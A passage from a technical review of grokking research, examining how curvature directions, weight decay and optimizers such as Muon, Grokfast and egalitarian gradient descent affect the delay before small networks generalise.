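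Xu calls this curvature transverse, or sideways, because the difference between the two end points lies almost entirely outside the few directions in which the weights have moved most. This is nearly automatic with 290,000 weights, because a random vector has only about 0.9% of its length within any given set of 24 directions. The measured share was 1.8 to 2.9 times that, so the difference was slightly more aligned with the main directions than a random vector would be.

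### Blocking and boosting

Xu also confined each gradient after step 500 to 16 main directions taken from an earlier run, and none of the 12 networks generalised. But confining the gradient to 16 random directions prevented grokking too, which is unsurprising in a network of this size.

Weaker blocking gave a clearer contrast. Removing three quarters of the outside part delayed grokking by 600–800 steps, while doing the same with random directions changed the time by less than 50 steps. Xu concludes that the specific directions matter. However, the random version hardly alters training. Nearly the whole gradient lies outside 16 random directions, so removing three quarters of that part shrinks the gradient to about a quarter of its size, and Adam largely cancels any uniform change in gradient size.

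In the experiment, grokking slowed down when movement outside the main directions got less weight. This is compatible with the slow-direction account, in which the useful directions may contribute little to the overall movement. But Xu did not measure the curvature along the suppressed directions, so we can't tell whether they were slow.

Xu boosted the defect on modular arithmetic by pushing the weights along the difference between the end points, with each push 50–500 times as long as a gradient step. All 27 runs generalised at about step 3,200, the same as without the pushes.

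*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports different results on two other tasks. In Dyck, a transformer with about 150,000 weights learns to track the nesting depth of brackets from 50 training sequences. In SCAN, a transformer with about 1.5 million weights translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions.

| Treatment | Dyck: steps to generalise | SCAN: steps to generalise |
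|---|---|---|
| None | 2,900 | 9,500–17,500 |
| One large kick | 1,500 | did not generalise |
| Repeated noise | about 40% fewer | 8,500 |
| Blocking the outside part | 4,500 | 28,500 |

A penalty meant as a softer form of blocking prevented grokking on SCAN, although full blocking only delayed it. Xu reports the benefit of noise on SCAN as 32% relative to the fastest untreated run, but going from 9,500 to 8,500 steps is a reduction of about 11%. Results also varied widely between seeds. At the same learning rate, three untreated Dyck runs took 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500 steps, so the blocked run was faster than one of them. However, Xu started the treated and untreated runs from the same initial weights, which makes the comparison fairer than this spread suggests.

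### From gradient to weight decay

An AdamW update is the sum of a gradient term and a weight-decay term. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) measured how much each term contributed along the leading direction of recent updates, on Dyck and SCAN with three seeds each. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 97.6% on Dyck and 88.7% on SCAN. At grokking, its share fell to 5.3% and 0.2%, and weight decay supplied the rest.

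The curvature along the leading update direction was only 0.08 in a grokked Dyck network, while in a network that had only memorised its training set it reached 1.84 along some of the weaker update directions. Of all the results in the series, these come closest to the null-direction account, in which weight decay moves the weights along directions where the loss is flat.

The timing fits that account less well. If shrinkage by weight decay caused the delay, we would expect it to dominate during the plateau, but it took over the leading direction only as the network generalised. It could still have been shrinking weaker directions earlier. On Dyck, the gradient's share was also back at 87% late in training.

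Xu found that the gradient and weight decay pushed the same way along the leading direction in every grokking run and in none of the controls. But the controls had no weight decay, so they could not have shown this alignment. Xu calls this evidence correlational. When Xu switched off weight decay after a Dyck network had grokked, test accuracy stayed at 97%, so the network did not need weight decay to keep the solution.

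It is also unclear whether leading update directions are usually flat. The theory paper *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) first assumes that they line up with the directions of largest curvature, and later derives that they line up with directions of small curvature. The derivation assumes that the gradient is about equally strong along all the curvature eigenvectors. On a quadratic loss with equal starting errors, the gradient along each eigenvector is instead proportional to its curvature. An update spectrum therefore can't replace a direct measurement of h.

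The theory paper also reports changes in the update gap in all 24 runs with weight decay and in 1 of 24 without it. These totals include the modular-arithmetic experiments, so they are only partly new evidence. The same author ran the original experiments and the replications. The grokking networks had at most about 1.5 million weights.

### Forecasts and patterns found afterwards

A signal can forecast when a network will generalise only if it appears beforehand and differs between runs that generalise at different times. The rise in Xu's defect usually comes early enough, but it is little help in predicting the step at which the network generalises. The table gives the step at which the rise began and the step at which test accuracy settled above 98%, for three seeds at each setting.

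| Task and learning rate | Seed 42 | Seed 137 | Seed 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000, then 1,800 | 1,500, then 16,000 | 1,500, then 4,000 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200, then 2,900 | 200, then 4,400 | 200, then 7,500 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500, then 29,000 | 1,000, then 44,000 | 9,000, then 32,000 |

On Dyck at the higher learning rate, the rise began at step 200 in every run, but the runs generalised anywhere from step 2,900 to step 7,500. At the lower rate, the run with the earliest rise generalised last. One other SCAN run grokked without any detected rise, which also weakens the claim that the rise is necessary.

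The warning time is the generalisation time t minus the step s at which the rise began. Xu finds that it grows as a power of t, with exponents between 1.13 and 1.27 on the three kinds of task, and concludes that slow runs give proportionally more warning. But if s were the same in every run, the slope on logarithmic axes would be t/(t − s), which is always above 1, even if the rise had nothing to do with generalisation. On SCAN, s varied only between 700 and 3,000, while t ranged from 1,700 to 115,000.

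A signal based on the movement of the weights since the start of training was less consistent. On Dyck, the share of this movement along its main direction began to fall at step 600, well before the network generalised at step 2,900. On SCAN, the share was still rising after the network generalised.

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues came closer to forecasting delayed generalisation in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023). They trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on addition modulo 97, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps and compared this with accuracy on held-out examples at step 10,000. The two measures formed similar patterns across the settings.

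The oscillations appear in the frequency spectrum of the loss, whereas Grokfast filters the gradients of individual weights. They indicate whether a network will generalise by step 10,000, but not when it will do so. The learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the final accuracy, so the resemblance between the two does not show that the oscillations help predict accuracy once those settings are known. Notsawo and colleagues also count every run that generalises as grokking, even if there is no long delay.

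They do predict times in another way, from the fraction r of the table used for training:

generalisation step = a r^(−γ) + b.

Here γ is a fitted exponent, not the number of features per sample. They fitted this curve to completed runs and used it to decide when to give up on new ones. This forecast is practical but doesn't use a spectrum.

Notsawo and colleagues also found that, for most of training, the largest eigenvalue in the curvature spectrum was large and the smallest was close to zero. They suggest that the network may be crossing a valley that is almost flat in most directions, where progress is slow, which is essentially the slow-direction account. But the flat directions that affect the test answers cannot be identified from the extreme eigenvalues, and Amir's examples with identical training runs showed that training measurements alone may not contain that information.

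### A sharp solution that the optimizer cannot enter

Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, propose almost the opposite explanation. They argue that the generalising solution lies where the loss is sharply curved, and that the optimizer cannot settle there at first. Plain gradient descent is stable only if the largest curvature eigenvalue h_max is below 2/η. AdamW divides each weight's step by √v + ε, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradient and ε is a small constant (here not the variance of a weak feature). Their condition becomes

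h_max < (2/η)(√v + ε).

In their account, the delay is the time v takes to grow large enough. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on modular addition, using a learning rate of 0.0001. At modulus 41, the network took about 200,000 steps to generalise, and the solution it reached had a curvature 721 times the initial stability limit.

That initial limit is calculated from ε alone, without v, although the gradients are not zero when training starts. With Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the limit would be 0.0002, and a curvature 721 times that would be only 0.14. Acharya and Dhakal also plot the limit using the measured v, and it rises to meet the curvature. But larger gradients at that point could be a consequence of the network's transition as well as its cause.

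They also added random noise of equal strength in every direction to stochastic gradient descent. This never produced perfect generalisation in a million steps, and they conclude that grokking requires the uneven noise of an adaptive optimizer. However, Prieto and colleagues could not get plain gradient descent to grok with cross-entropy either, because its updates became too small, so the failure may not be due to the shape of the noise. The delay also disappeared in this network at moduli of 67 and above, whereas Xu's transformers grok at modulus 97, so the explanation may not apply to other networks even if it is correct for this one.

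A network can have a large h_max in one direction and almost no curvature in the direction it is currently moving, so Acharya and Dhakal's sharp solution doesn't directly contradict Xu's flat leading direction.

### Learning outside the sharpest directions

Studies of ordinary training give some support to the idea that flatter directions matter. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that the gradient soon lies almost entirely within the few sharpest directions, about as many as there are classes in the data. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, tested whether learning takes place there by restricting the updates to those directions, and the training loss stopped falling. They saw similar behaviour with large learning rates, momentum and adaptive optimizers.

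In the quadratic example, the gradient can point almost entirely along the sharp direction while most of the excess loss comes from the slow one. Suppose batch noise keeps an error of 0.01 in the direction with h = 1, while an error of 1 remains in the direction with h = 0.001. The gradient is then 0.01 along the first direction and 0.001 along the second, but the second accounts for about 91% of the excess loss.

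Later experiments gave similar results. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that removing the sharpest directions from the updates left the fall in training loss unchanged, although training from scratch this way was often unstable at larger learning rates. In *BSFA* (2025), changing the size of the updates markedly affected training speed only outside the sharpest directions. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds the same difference between the sharpest directions and the rest when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average the weights.

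This supports only part of the slow-direction account of grokking. Nearly all of weight space lies outside the sharpest directions, including many directions of moderate curvature. The experiments also track training loss, and restricting updates in this way does not show which directions delay success on new examples.

Whether networks can train in the "bulk" of directions also depends on how the bulk is defined. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts directions by how strongly the final weights depend on the initial ones, and calls the largest group the bulk. Training restricted to this group made almost no progress, whereas networks train well when the bulk is defined as the directions that remain after removing those with the sharpest curvature.

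### Memorised content in flat directions

Flat directions can matter without containing the general solution. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and image classifiers with 86 million. They split weight matrices into components and ranked these by approximate curvature, averaged over many examples. In one layer of OLMo-2, the flattest half of the components responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to text the model had not memorised.

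A direction that the model uses to memorise one example can be sharp for that example but flat on average, because the average includes all the examples that don't use it. If one of 10,000 training examples has a curvature of 100 along such a direction and the rest have zero, the average is 0.01. A direction that every example uses, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Gradient descent is therefore slower along the memorised direction, since its speed depends on the average curvature.

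If these curvatures also held during training, a network would learn the shared structure quickly and the individual examples slowly, the reverse of the order in grokking. But Merullo and colleagues measured finished models, so their result does not show when the models learned either. Removing the flat components suppressed the recitation of memorised text and largely preserved logical reasoning, but it also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts. Flat components therefore contain more than memorised passages, and Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on specialised directions that few other tasks use.

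In a network trained only on modular addition, by contrast, the rule helps with every example. By the same averaging argument, directions that implement the rule should be relatively sharp once the network has learned it. They could still be flat earlier, as in the theory of Pracher and colleagues, where the curvature along a useful frequency grows as the features form. Testing this would require measuring the curvature along those directions throughout the plateau, including before the circuit is easy to identify.

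## Speeding up the slow directions

If slow directions cause the delay, making the network learn at the same speed in every direction should remove it. Several optimizers are designed to do roughly this, and networks trained with them often grok much sooner. But these optimizers also change other things, including the length of each step, so a shorter delay is not enough to show that slow directions caused the original one.

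For a linear model with squared loss, the exact remedy is to multiply the gradient by the inverse of the data covariance R. The gradient is R(w − w*), so

w(k+1) = w(k) − ηR⁻¹R(w(k) − w*), and hence w(k) − w* = (1 − η)ᵏ (w(0) − w*).

The eigenvalues cancel, so the error shrinks by the same factor in every direction. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob analyse this rule in their two-feature model. With the settings of the worked example (η = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and τ = 10), the rule cuts the plateau from about 23,000 steps to 23.

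### Egalitarian gradient descent

For neural networks they propose a different rule, egalitarian gradient descent (EGD), which works on the gradient matrix G of one layer:

1. Compute G from the current batch as usual.
2. Split it into its singular value decomposition, G = USVᵀ. Each column of U pairs with a column of V to form one pattern of change, and the diagonal matrix S holds the strengths of the patterns.
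3. Set every non-zero strength to 1, which leaves UVᵀ.
4. Update the weights with UVᵀ in place of G.

If two patterns have strengths 10 and 0.01, ordinary gradient descent moves the weights 1,000 times further along the stronger one, while EGD moves them equally far along both. When the gradient matrix G has full row rank, EGD's transformed gradient equals (GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob tested EGD on two-layer ReLU networks, changing only the gradient of the hidden layer. The tasks were modular arithmetic, with half of all input pairs used for training, and sparse parity, in which the network must determine whether a few secret positions in a string of random bits contain an odd number of ones. They also tried a simpler method, column scaling, which divides each column of G by its length. The table gives the number of epochs from the start of training to 95% test accuracy.

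| Task | Plain SGD | EGD | Column scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 79 | 10,099 | 222 | 863 |
| Addition modulo 97 | 5,392 | 116 | 328 |
| Addition modulo 127 | 3,293 | 62 | 133 |
| Parity of 2 bits out of 400 | 7,873 | 109 | 520 |
| Parity of 3 bits out of 100 | 1,784 | 115 | 120 |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 50 | 5,273 | 254 | not reached |

Multiplication gave almost the same times as addition. The savings in computing time were smaller, because each decomposition takes extra work. At modulus 97, for example, EGD cut the time for addition from 157 seconds to 11.

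Weight decay on fixed null directions probably doesn't explain so short a delay. If the decay acts outside the transformed gradient, the listed learning rate of 0.7 and weight decay of 0.0001 give a null component a time constant of about 14,300 steps, or 1,500 epochs. By epoch 116, weight decay alone would have shrunk it by less than a tenth. EGD's large updates could still have outgrown the initial weights and made them unimportant.

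EGD also does more than speed up training. On modular arithmetic, it took the weights along a different path from plain SGD and into a different region. On a quadratic loss with a single minimum, a preconditioner would change the path but not the end point.

### The rule analysed and the rule used

The theory covers multiplication by R⁻¹, but the network experiments use UVᵀ. For a linear model with one output, these are very different. The gradient matrix is then a single row g, so GGᵀ is just the number |g|², and

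(GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G = g / |g|.

A single row has only one singular value, its length, so there are no others to equalise it with. Setting that value to 1 changes how far the weights move but not in which direction.

In the two-feature model, the strong feature's weight would reach its target within a few steps and then jump back and forth across it, because the steps never get shorter. The effective learning rate, η/|g|, settles near 2/m₂, the largest value at which the strong direction remains stable. The weak feature's weight then decays with a time constant of m₂/(2ε), or about 1,270 steps. The plateau lasts about 2,900 steps, which is shorter than 23,000, but its length still doubles if ε is halved. Plain gradient descent with the largest stable learning rate would do about as well.

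Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob plot a simulation of the two-feature model in which the test error vanishes within a few steps, however long the initial weight vector is. They call the method EGD in the caption but attribute the result to the inverse-covariance rule in the text, and the behaviour fits that rule. Under the UVᵀ rule, no step is longer than η, so an initial weight of 64 on the weak feature would need at least 63/η steps to fall to 0.6. The plot therefore appears to support preconditioning by the inverse covariance, not the UVᵀ rule used in the networks.

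With several outputs, the UVᵀ rule can equalise speeds. Suppose one output has an error of 1 only on the strong feature, and another has an error of 1 only on the weak one. With variances of 1 and 0.001, G is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.001, and UVᵀ is the identity. Both errors then shrink by η per step. This amount doesn't depend on the size of the error, so an error of 10 takes ten times as long to remove as an error of 1. In general, the effect of the rule depends on how the slow directions are spread over the outputs.

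In the one-output model, each column of the gradient is a single number, so column scaling divides it by its size and leaves only its sign. Both weights then move by η at every step, and the plateau ends after about 54 steps. This simplified version of EGD therefore equalises the speeds in the model that motivates EGD, although EGD itself does not. Column scaling works there because the slow direction lies exactly along a weight axis.

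Column scaling does not generally make the singular values equal in the networks. It still reached 95% accuracy on modular addition 12 to 25 times sooner than plain SGD, so much of the improvement does not require equal singular values. However, it failed on four-bit parity, so it is not a complete substitute for equalising them.

### The step-size objection

EGD, column scaling and similar methods all fix the size of the update. If G has r non-zero singular values, UVᵀ has length √r, however small the gradient becomes. EGD's steps therefore stay the same length as the network fits its training set, whereas plain SGD's steps shrink and late learning slows down. Keeping the steps long could shorten the plateau even without equalising the directions.

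A simple control experiment would replace G by √r G/|G|, where |G| is the length of G treated as a single vector. This update is exactly as long as EGD's but keeps the original proportions between the patterns. If it shortened the delay as much as EGD does, the equalising would be unnecessary. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob do not include this comparison, and the closest substitutes come from experiments with Muon.

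Muon is an optimizer that applies nearly the same rule as EGD, but to a running average of the gradients. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) measured Muon's steps in a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113 and had a training loss of about 0.00000015. Over about 700 steps, the gradient of the hidden layers nearly quadrupled, while the length of Muon's step changed by only about 3%.

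*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) first reported that Muon speeds up grokking. Networks reached 95% test accuracy after an average of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW, across six tasks and three versions of softmax. Janati and colleagues found median times of 5,400 steps with Muon and 8,300 with AdamW over five seeds, but they chose the AdamW settings partly for stability. The fastest runs in their searches took 5,400 steps with Muon and 6,300 with AdamW.

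These gains of 1.2 to 1.5 times are much smaller than EGD's gains over plain SGD. AdamW already rescales its steps when gradients shrink, so we would expect a smaller gap if step size accounts for much of the benefit. But the networks and tasks differ, and comparisons between optimizers depend heavily on tuning. Manir and Rupa found that an apparent 2.18-fold gap between two architectures shrank to 1.11-fold once they used consistent settings for each. In another of their experiments, the delay ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps across seeds of the same network.

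Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, took Muon apart to see which ingredient matters. Muon doesn't compute UVᵀ exactly. It divides the matrix by its overall length and then replaces each singular value σ by

3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵,

usually five times in a row. This is called Newton–Schulz iteration. Singular values of 0.9 and 0.01 become 0.82 and 0.034 after one iteration, and 0.68 and 0.70 after five. *Phases of Muon* makes the general point that each iteration multiplies the smallest singular values by about 3.44, so one iteration leaves their ratios to one another almost unchanged.

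On addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001, Wang measured these average times over five seeds:

| Optimizer for the hidden layers | First step at 95% test accuracy | Step from which it stays there |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |
| Running average of gradients, not equalised | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| Muon, one iteration | 1,544 | 3,136 |
| Muon, five iterations | 1,856 | 1,856 |

Wang concludes that equalising the singular values causes the speedup. But the version without equalising also skipped the division by the overall length, so its steps shrank with the gradients. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the singular values from that of the step size.

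The version with one iteration reached 95% first, although it equalised the singular values much less than the standard version and took shorter steps. Its step length before scaling is at most 3.44, compared with about 10 for five iterations on a full-rank 128 × 128 matrix. Neither more equal singular values nor longer steps can therefore explain why it reached 95% before the standard version. However, networks trained with one iteration often lost their accuracy again, and five iterations were clearly better by the stricter measure.

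Janati and colleagues removed both the length normalisation and the Newton–Schulz iteration, and raised the learning rate of the hidden layers tenfold to 0.3. In all three runs at this rate, the network generalised at step 3,100, compared with step 5,400 for Muon. So a network can grok faster than with Muon without any equalising. This isn't the matched control either, because the steps still varied with the gradient. If the weight-decay coefficient stayed the same, raising the learning rate also made weight decay ten times as strong per step. All these runs later failed with infinite or undefined losses.

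Two studies outside grokking come closer to controlling for step size. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that gradient descent with steps of matched length did not reproduce Muon's behaviour in matrix sensing, the recovery of a matrix from indirect measurements. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) reports that a small language model trained almost as well as with full Muon when the optimizer equalised all but the few largest singular values. Equalising only the largest ones eventually did worse than SGD with normalised steps. The small singular values therefore affect training in these tasks through more than step size, but neither study measured a grokking delay.

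Step size may not be the main influence on grokking. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports that the total size of the weights changed the delay by an order of magnitude, while the learning rate had a smaller effect. An optimizer that fixes the length of its steps can also change the size of the weights, so a complete control would have to record both step length and weight size.

### Grokfast and gradients that change slowly

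Grokfast takes a different approach. It keeps a running average of past gradients and adds a multiple of it to the current one. If g(k) is the gradient at step k, the average and the new gradient are

ḡ(k) = bḡ(k−1) + (1 − b)g(k)

ĝ(k) = g(k) + aḡ(k),

and the optimizer uses ĝ instead of g. The number b sets how long the average remembers, and a sets how strongly to amplify it. A component that keeps pointing the same way builds up in the average, while one that keeps changing sign cancels out. Lee and colleagues recommend b between 0.8 and 0.99 and a between 0.1 and 5. An earlier version of the method, which needs much more memory, takes the plain average of the last 100 gradients or so.

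They tested the earlier version on a two-layer transformer learning multiplication modulo 97:

| Treatment | Steps to 95% test accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,890 | 1 |
| Filter from the start | 2,940 | 13.6 |
| Filter from step 500, after the training set is fitted | 1,920 | 20.8 |
| Filter and weight decay | about 790 | 50.5 |
| Averaged gradient alone from step 500 | never | – |

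The well-known speedup of more than 50 times compares a run using both the filter and weight decay with a run using neither. The filter alone gave a speedup of 13.6 times. Weight decay of the same strength without the filter made training unstable.

Lee and colleagues started from the idea that the quickly changing part of the gradient produces overfitting and the slowly changing part produces generalisation. But using the averaged gradient alone failed, which shows that the two parts' roles aren't so separate. They conclude that fast grokking needs both.

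If the gradient along a fixed slow direction hardly changes over 100 steps, the filter multiplies it by 1 + a, which is 6 for the value a = 5 used here. On a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent would then move six times as fast in that direction. The speed-up of 13.6 is larger, so something else must contribute, such as changes in the network's features or the filter's interaction with Adam.

Changing slowly over time also differs from having a small singular value. For example, a gradient matrix could have a strong pattern that keeps the same strength at every step and a weak one that changes sign at every step, perhaps because of batch noise.

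| Pattern | Original gradient | After Grokfast (a = 5) | After EGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and steady | 10 | 60 | 1 |
| Weak and alternating | ±0.1 | ±0.1 | ±1 |

Grokfast raises the ratio of the strong pattern to the weak one from 100 to 600, while EGD lowers it to 1. The two methods have similar effects only when the weak patterns are also the steady ones, as on a noiseless quadratic loss once the fast directions have settled. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob describe EGD as inheriting Grokfast's filtering effect, but Grokfast's success does not confirm that small singular values cause the delay.

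They also compared the two methods directly, using the Grokfast study's settings and code. A three-layer network learned MNIST digits with AdamW, and a two-layer transformer learned multiplication modulo 97 with Adam. Some versions of EGD used an approximate decomposition that sets the largest singular values to 1 and discards the rest.

| Method | MNIST: steps to 85% | Multiplication: steps to 95% |
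|---|---|---|
| AdamW or Adam alone | 43,100 | 55,780 |
| Grokfast | 1,800 | 910 |
| EGD | 700 | 1,170 |
| EGD, largest singular values only | 500 (4 kept) | 980 (36 kept) |

EGD was faster on MNIST, while Grokfast was slightly faster on multiplication, where EGD was applied to only one layer of the transformer. Full EGD made the transformer's training very unstable, but training with the approximate version was steadier than with Grokfast. EGD doesn't need to store past gradients.

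These results are some evidence that step size is not the whole explanation. Adam already adjusts for the size of each weight's gradient, so fixing the gradient's overall size beforehand should make little difference. The control is imperfect because Adam adjusts with a delay and its steps still shrink when gradients become extremely small. EGD's gradients never become that small.

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the slow-direction account. On MNIST, the network learned faster when the optimizer kept only four patterns per layer and discarded the rest, including the weakest ones, which EGD was meant to help. On addition modulo 97, discarding patterns slowed learning, as expected. Keeping 128 of them raised the time from 116 to 139 epochs, and keeping 64 raised it to 237. The results on parity were erratic. With two secret bits, keeping 40 patterns cut the time from 109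 epochs to 42, but keeping 30 raised it to 424.

Discarding a weak pattern at one step does not permanently exclude that direction. The patterns change from step to step, and a direction with small curvature can produce a relatively strong gradient once the others have converged. The MNIST result is therefore evidence against the need to equalise all singular values, but not against a role for slow curvature directions.

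Methods with other rationales also shorten the delay. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), GrokAlign accelerated grokking more than either Grokfast or the orthogonal gradient of Prieto and colleagues. GrokAlign is meant to make the change from lazy to rich training happen earlier. In *Decomposed Learning*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams write each weight matrix as a product of three matrices in the form of a singular value decomposition. This reduced grokking on modular addition, and sometimes eliminated it, without any rule for equalising the gradient.

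### Gauss–Newton in the lazy phase

Gauss–Newton methods are closer to the inverse-covariance rule because they use an estimate of the curvature itself. If J is the matrix of gradients of the network's training outputs, JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel, whose eigenvalues set the speeds of plain gradient descent. The Levenberg–Marquardt method, a damped form of Gauss–Newton, multiplies the gradient by (JᵀJ + δI)⁻¹, where δ is a small positive number. In lazy training, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h then shrinks at the rate

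h / (h + δ) instead of h.

With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001 and δ = 0.001, the rates are 0.999 and 0.5. The thousandfold difference in speed becomes twofold. As δ goes to zero, the method turns into Gauss–Newton, and all directions with non-zero curvature learn at the same rate. (In practice, the calculation leaves out eigenvalues below some cutoff.)

If h is zero, the rate is still zero, because a null direction has no gradient for preconditioning to multiply. In a linear model, Gauss–Newton can therefore help distinguish two easily confused causes of delay. It should remove a delay caused by slow directions, but it should leave a delay caused by null directions in place unless it also rescales the weight decay.

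*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* tested the idea on MNIST, in networks whose initial weights were up to eight times the usual size. Levenberg–Marquardt shortened the gap between training and test accuracy, as the slow-direction account predicts, but it reached a lower final test accuracy than AdamW and Adam. Switching to a first-order optimizer after the lazy phase restored it.

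Like Kumar and colleagues, the researchers interpret grokking as a transition from lazy to rich training. They suggest that second-order methods get through the lazy phase quickly but then stay close to it. In this view, slow directions prolong the lazy phase, and good test accuracy still depends on the features the network learns afterwards. If the only obstacle were slow progress along fixed directions towards a single solution, the preconditioned network should have ended as accurate as the others. The result suggests that slow directions contribute to the length of the delay but do not fully explain why the network generalises.

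### When equal speeds hurt

Gradient descent fits the noise along slow directions late in training, and equalising the speeds removes this protection against overfitting. Levi's linear model near the interpolation threshold shows both this drawback and the benefit. With clean labels, applying R⁻¹ makes the training and test losses shrink by the same factor at each step, which eliminates the delay.

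Now let the student start from zero and the teacher's weights have length 1, with γ = 0.9 and label noise of variance 0.25. The fitted noise would eventually add 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 to the test loss. If all directions learn at the same speed and a fraction s of the initial error remains, then

test loss = s² + 2.25(1 − s)².

If all directions are learned at the same speed, the lowest possible test loss, reached at the best stopping time, is 0.69. That is almost double the loss of about 0.35 under the best possible weight decay. Advani and Saxe estimate that stopping plain gradient descent early does almost as well as the best weight decay.

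In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) identify a more basic problem. Whitening transforms the inputs so that every feature has variance 1 and no two features are correlated. For a linear model, gradient descent on whitened inputs takes the same steps as the inverse-covariance rule on the original inputs. Wadia and colleagues prove that a model with a fully connected first layer can generalise only by using the dot products between pairs of inputs, which measure how similar the examples are.

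If there are at least as many features as examples, whitening the whole dataset can make every pair of examples orthogonal, and so equally dissimilar. The training set then carries no information about which test examples resemble which training examples. In experiments, whitening and some second-order methods also reduced or prevented generalisation, even when the theorem's assumptions did not strictly hold. Regularised second-order methods lost less information while still training faster, and in some cases they improved generalisation.

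Work such as *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) has continued the argument about second-order methods. One source of disagreement is which covariance to invert. In Levi's model, inverting the covariance over all possible inputs changes nothing, while inverting the sample covariance also speeds up the fitting of noise.

*How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) finds that the effect of preconditioning depends on which features it emphasises. Generalisation to a new distribution improved when the preconditioner strengthened features that stay reliable and weakened those only accidentally related to the labels. Treating all directions equally is therefore a good choice only if the weak directions correspond to reliable features.

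Muon can also learn too many things at once. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a task in which transformers are trained on the skips 1, 2, 3, −2 and −3, then tested on the unseen skip −1. Transformers trained with SGD generalised to the new skip, but those trained with Muon did not. In a small attention model, gradient descent found a simple solution, while its equalised version activated every attention head. The paper attributes such failures to the loss of gradient descent's simplicity bias, its tendency to build a solution from a few strong components before adding weaker ones.
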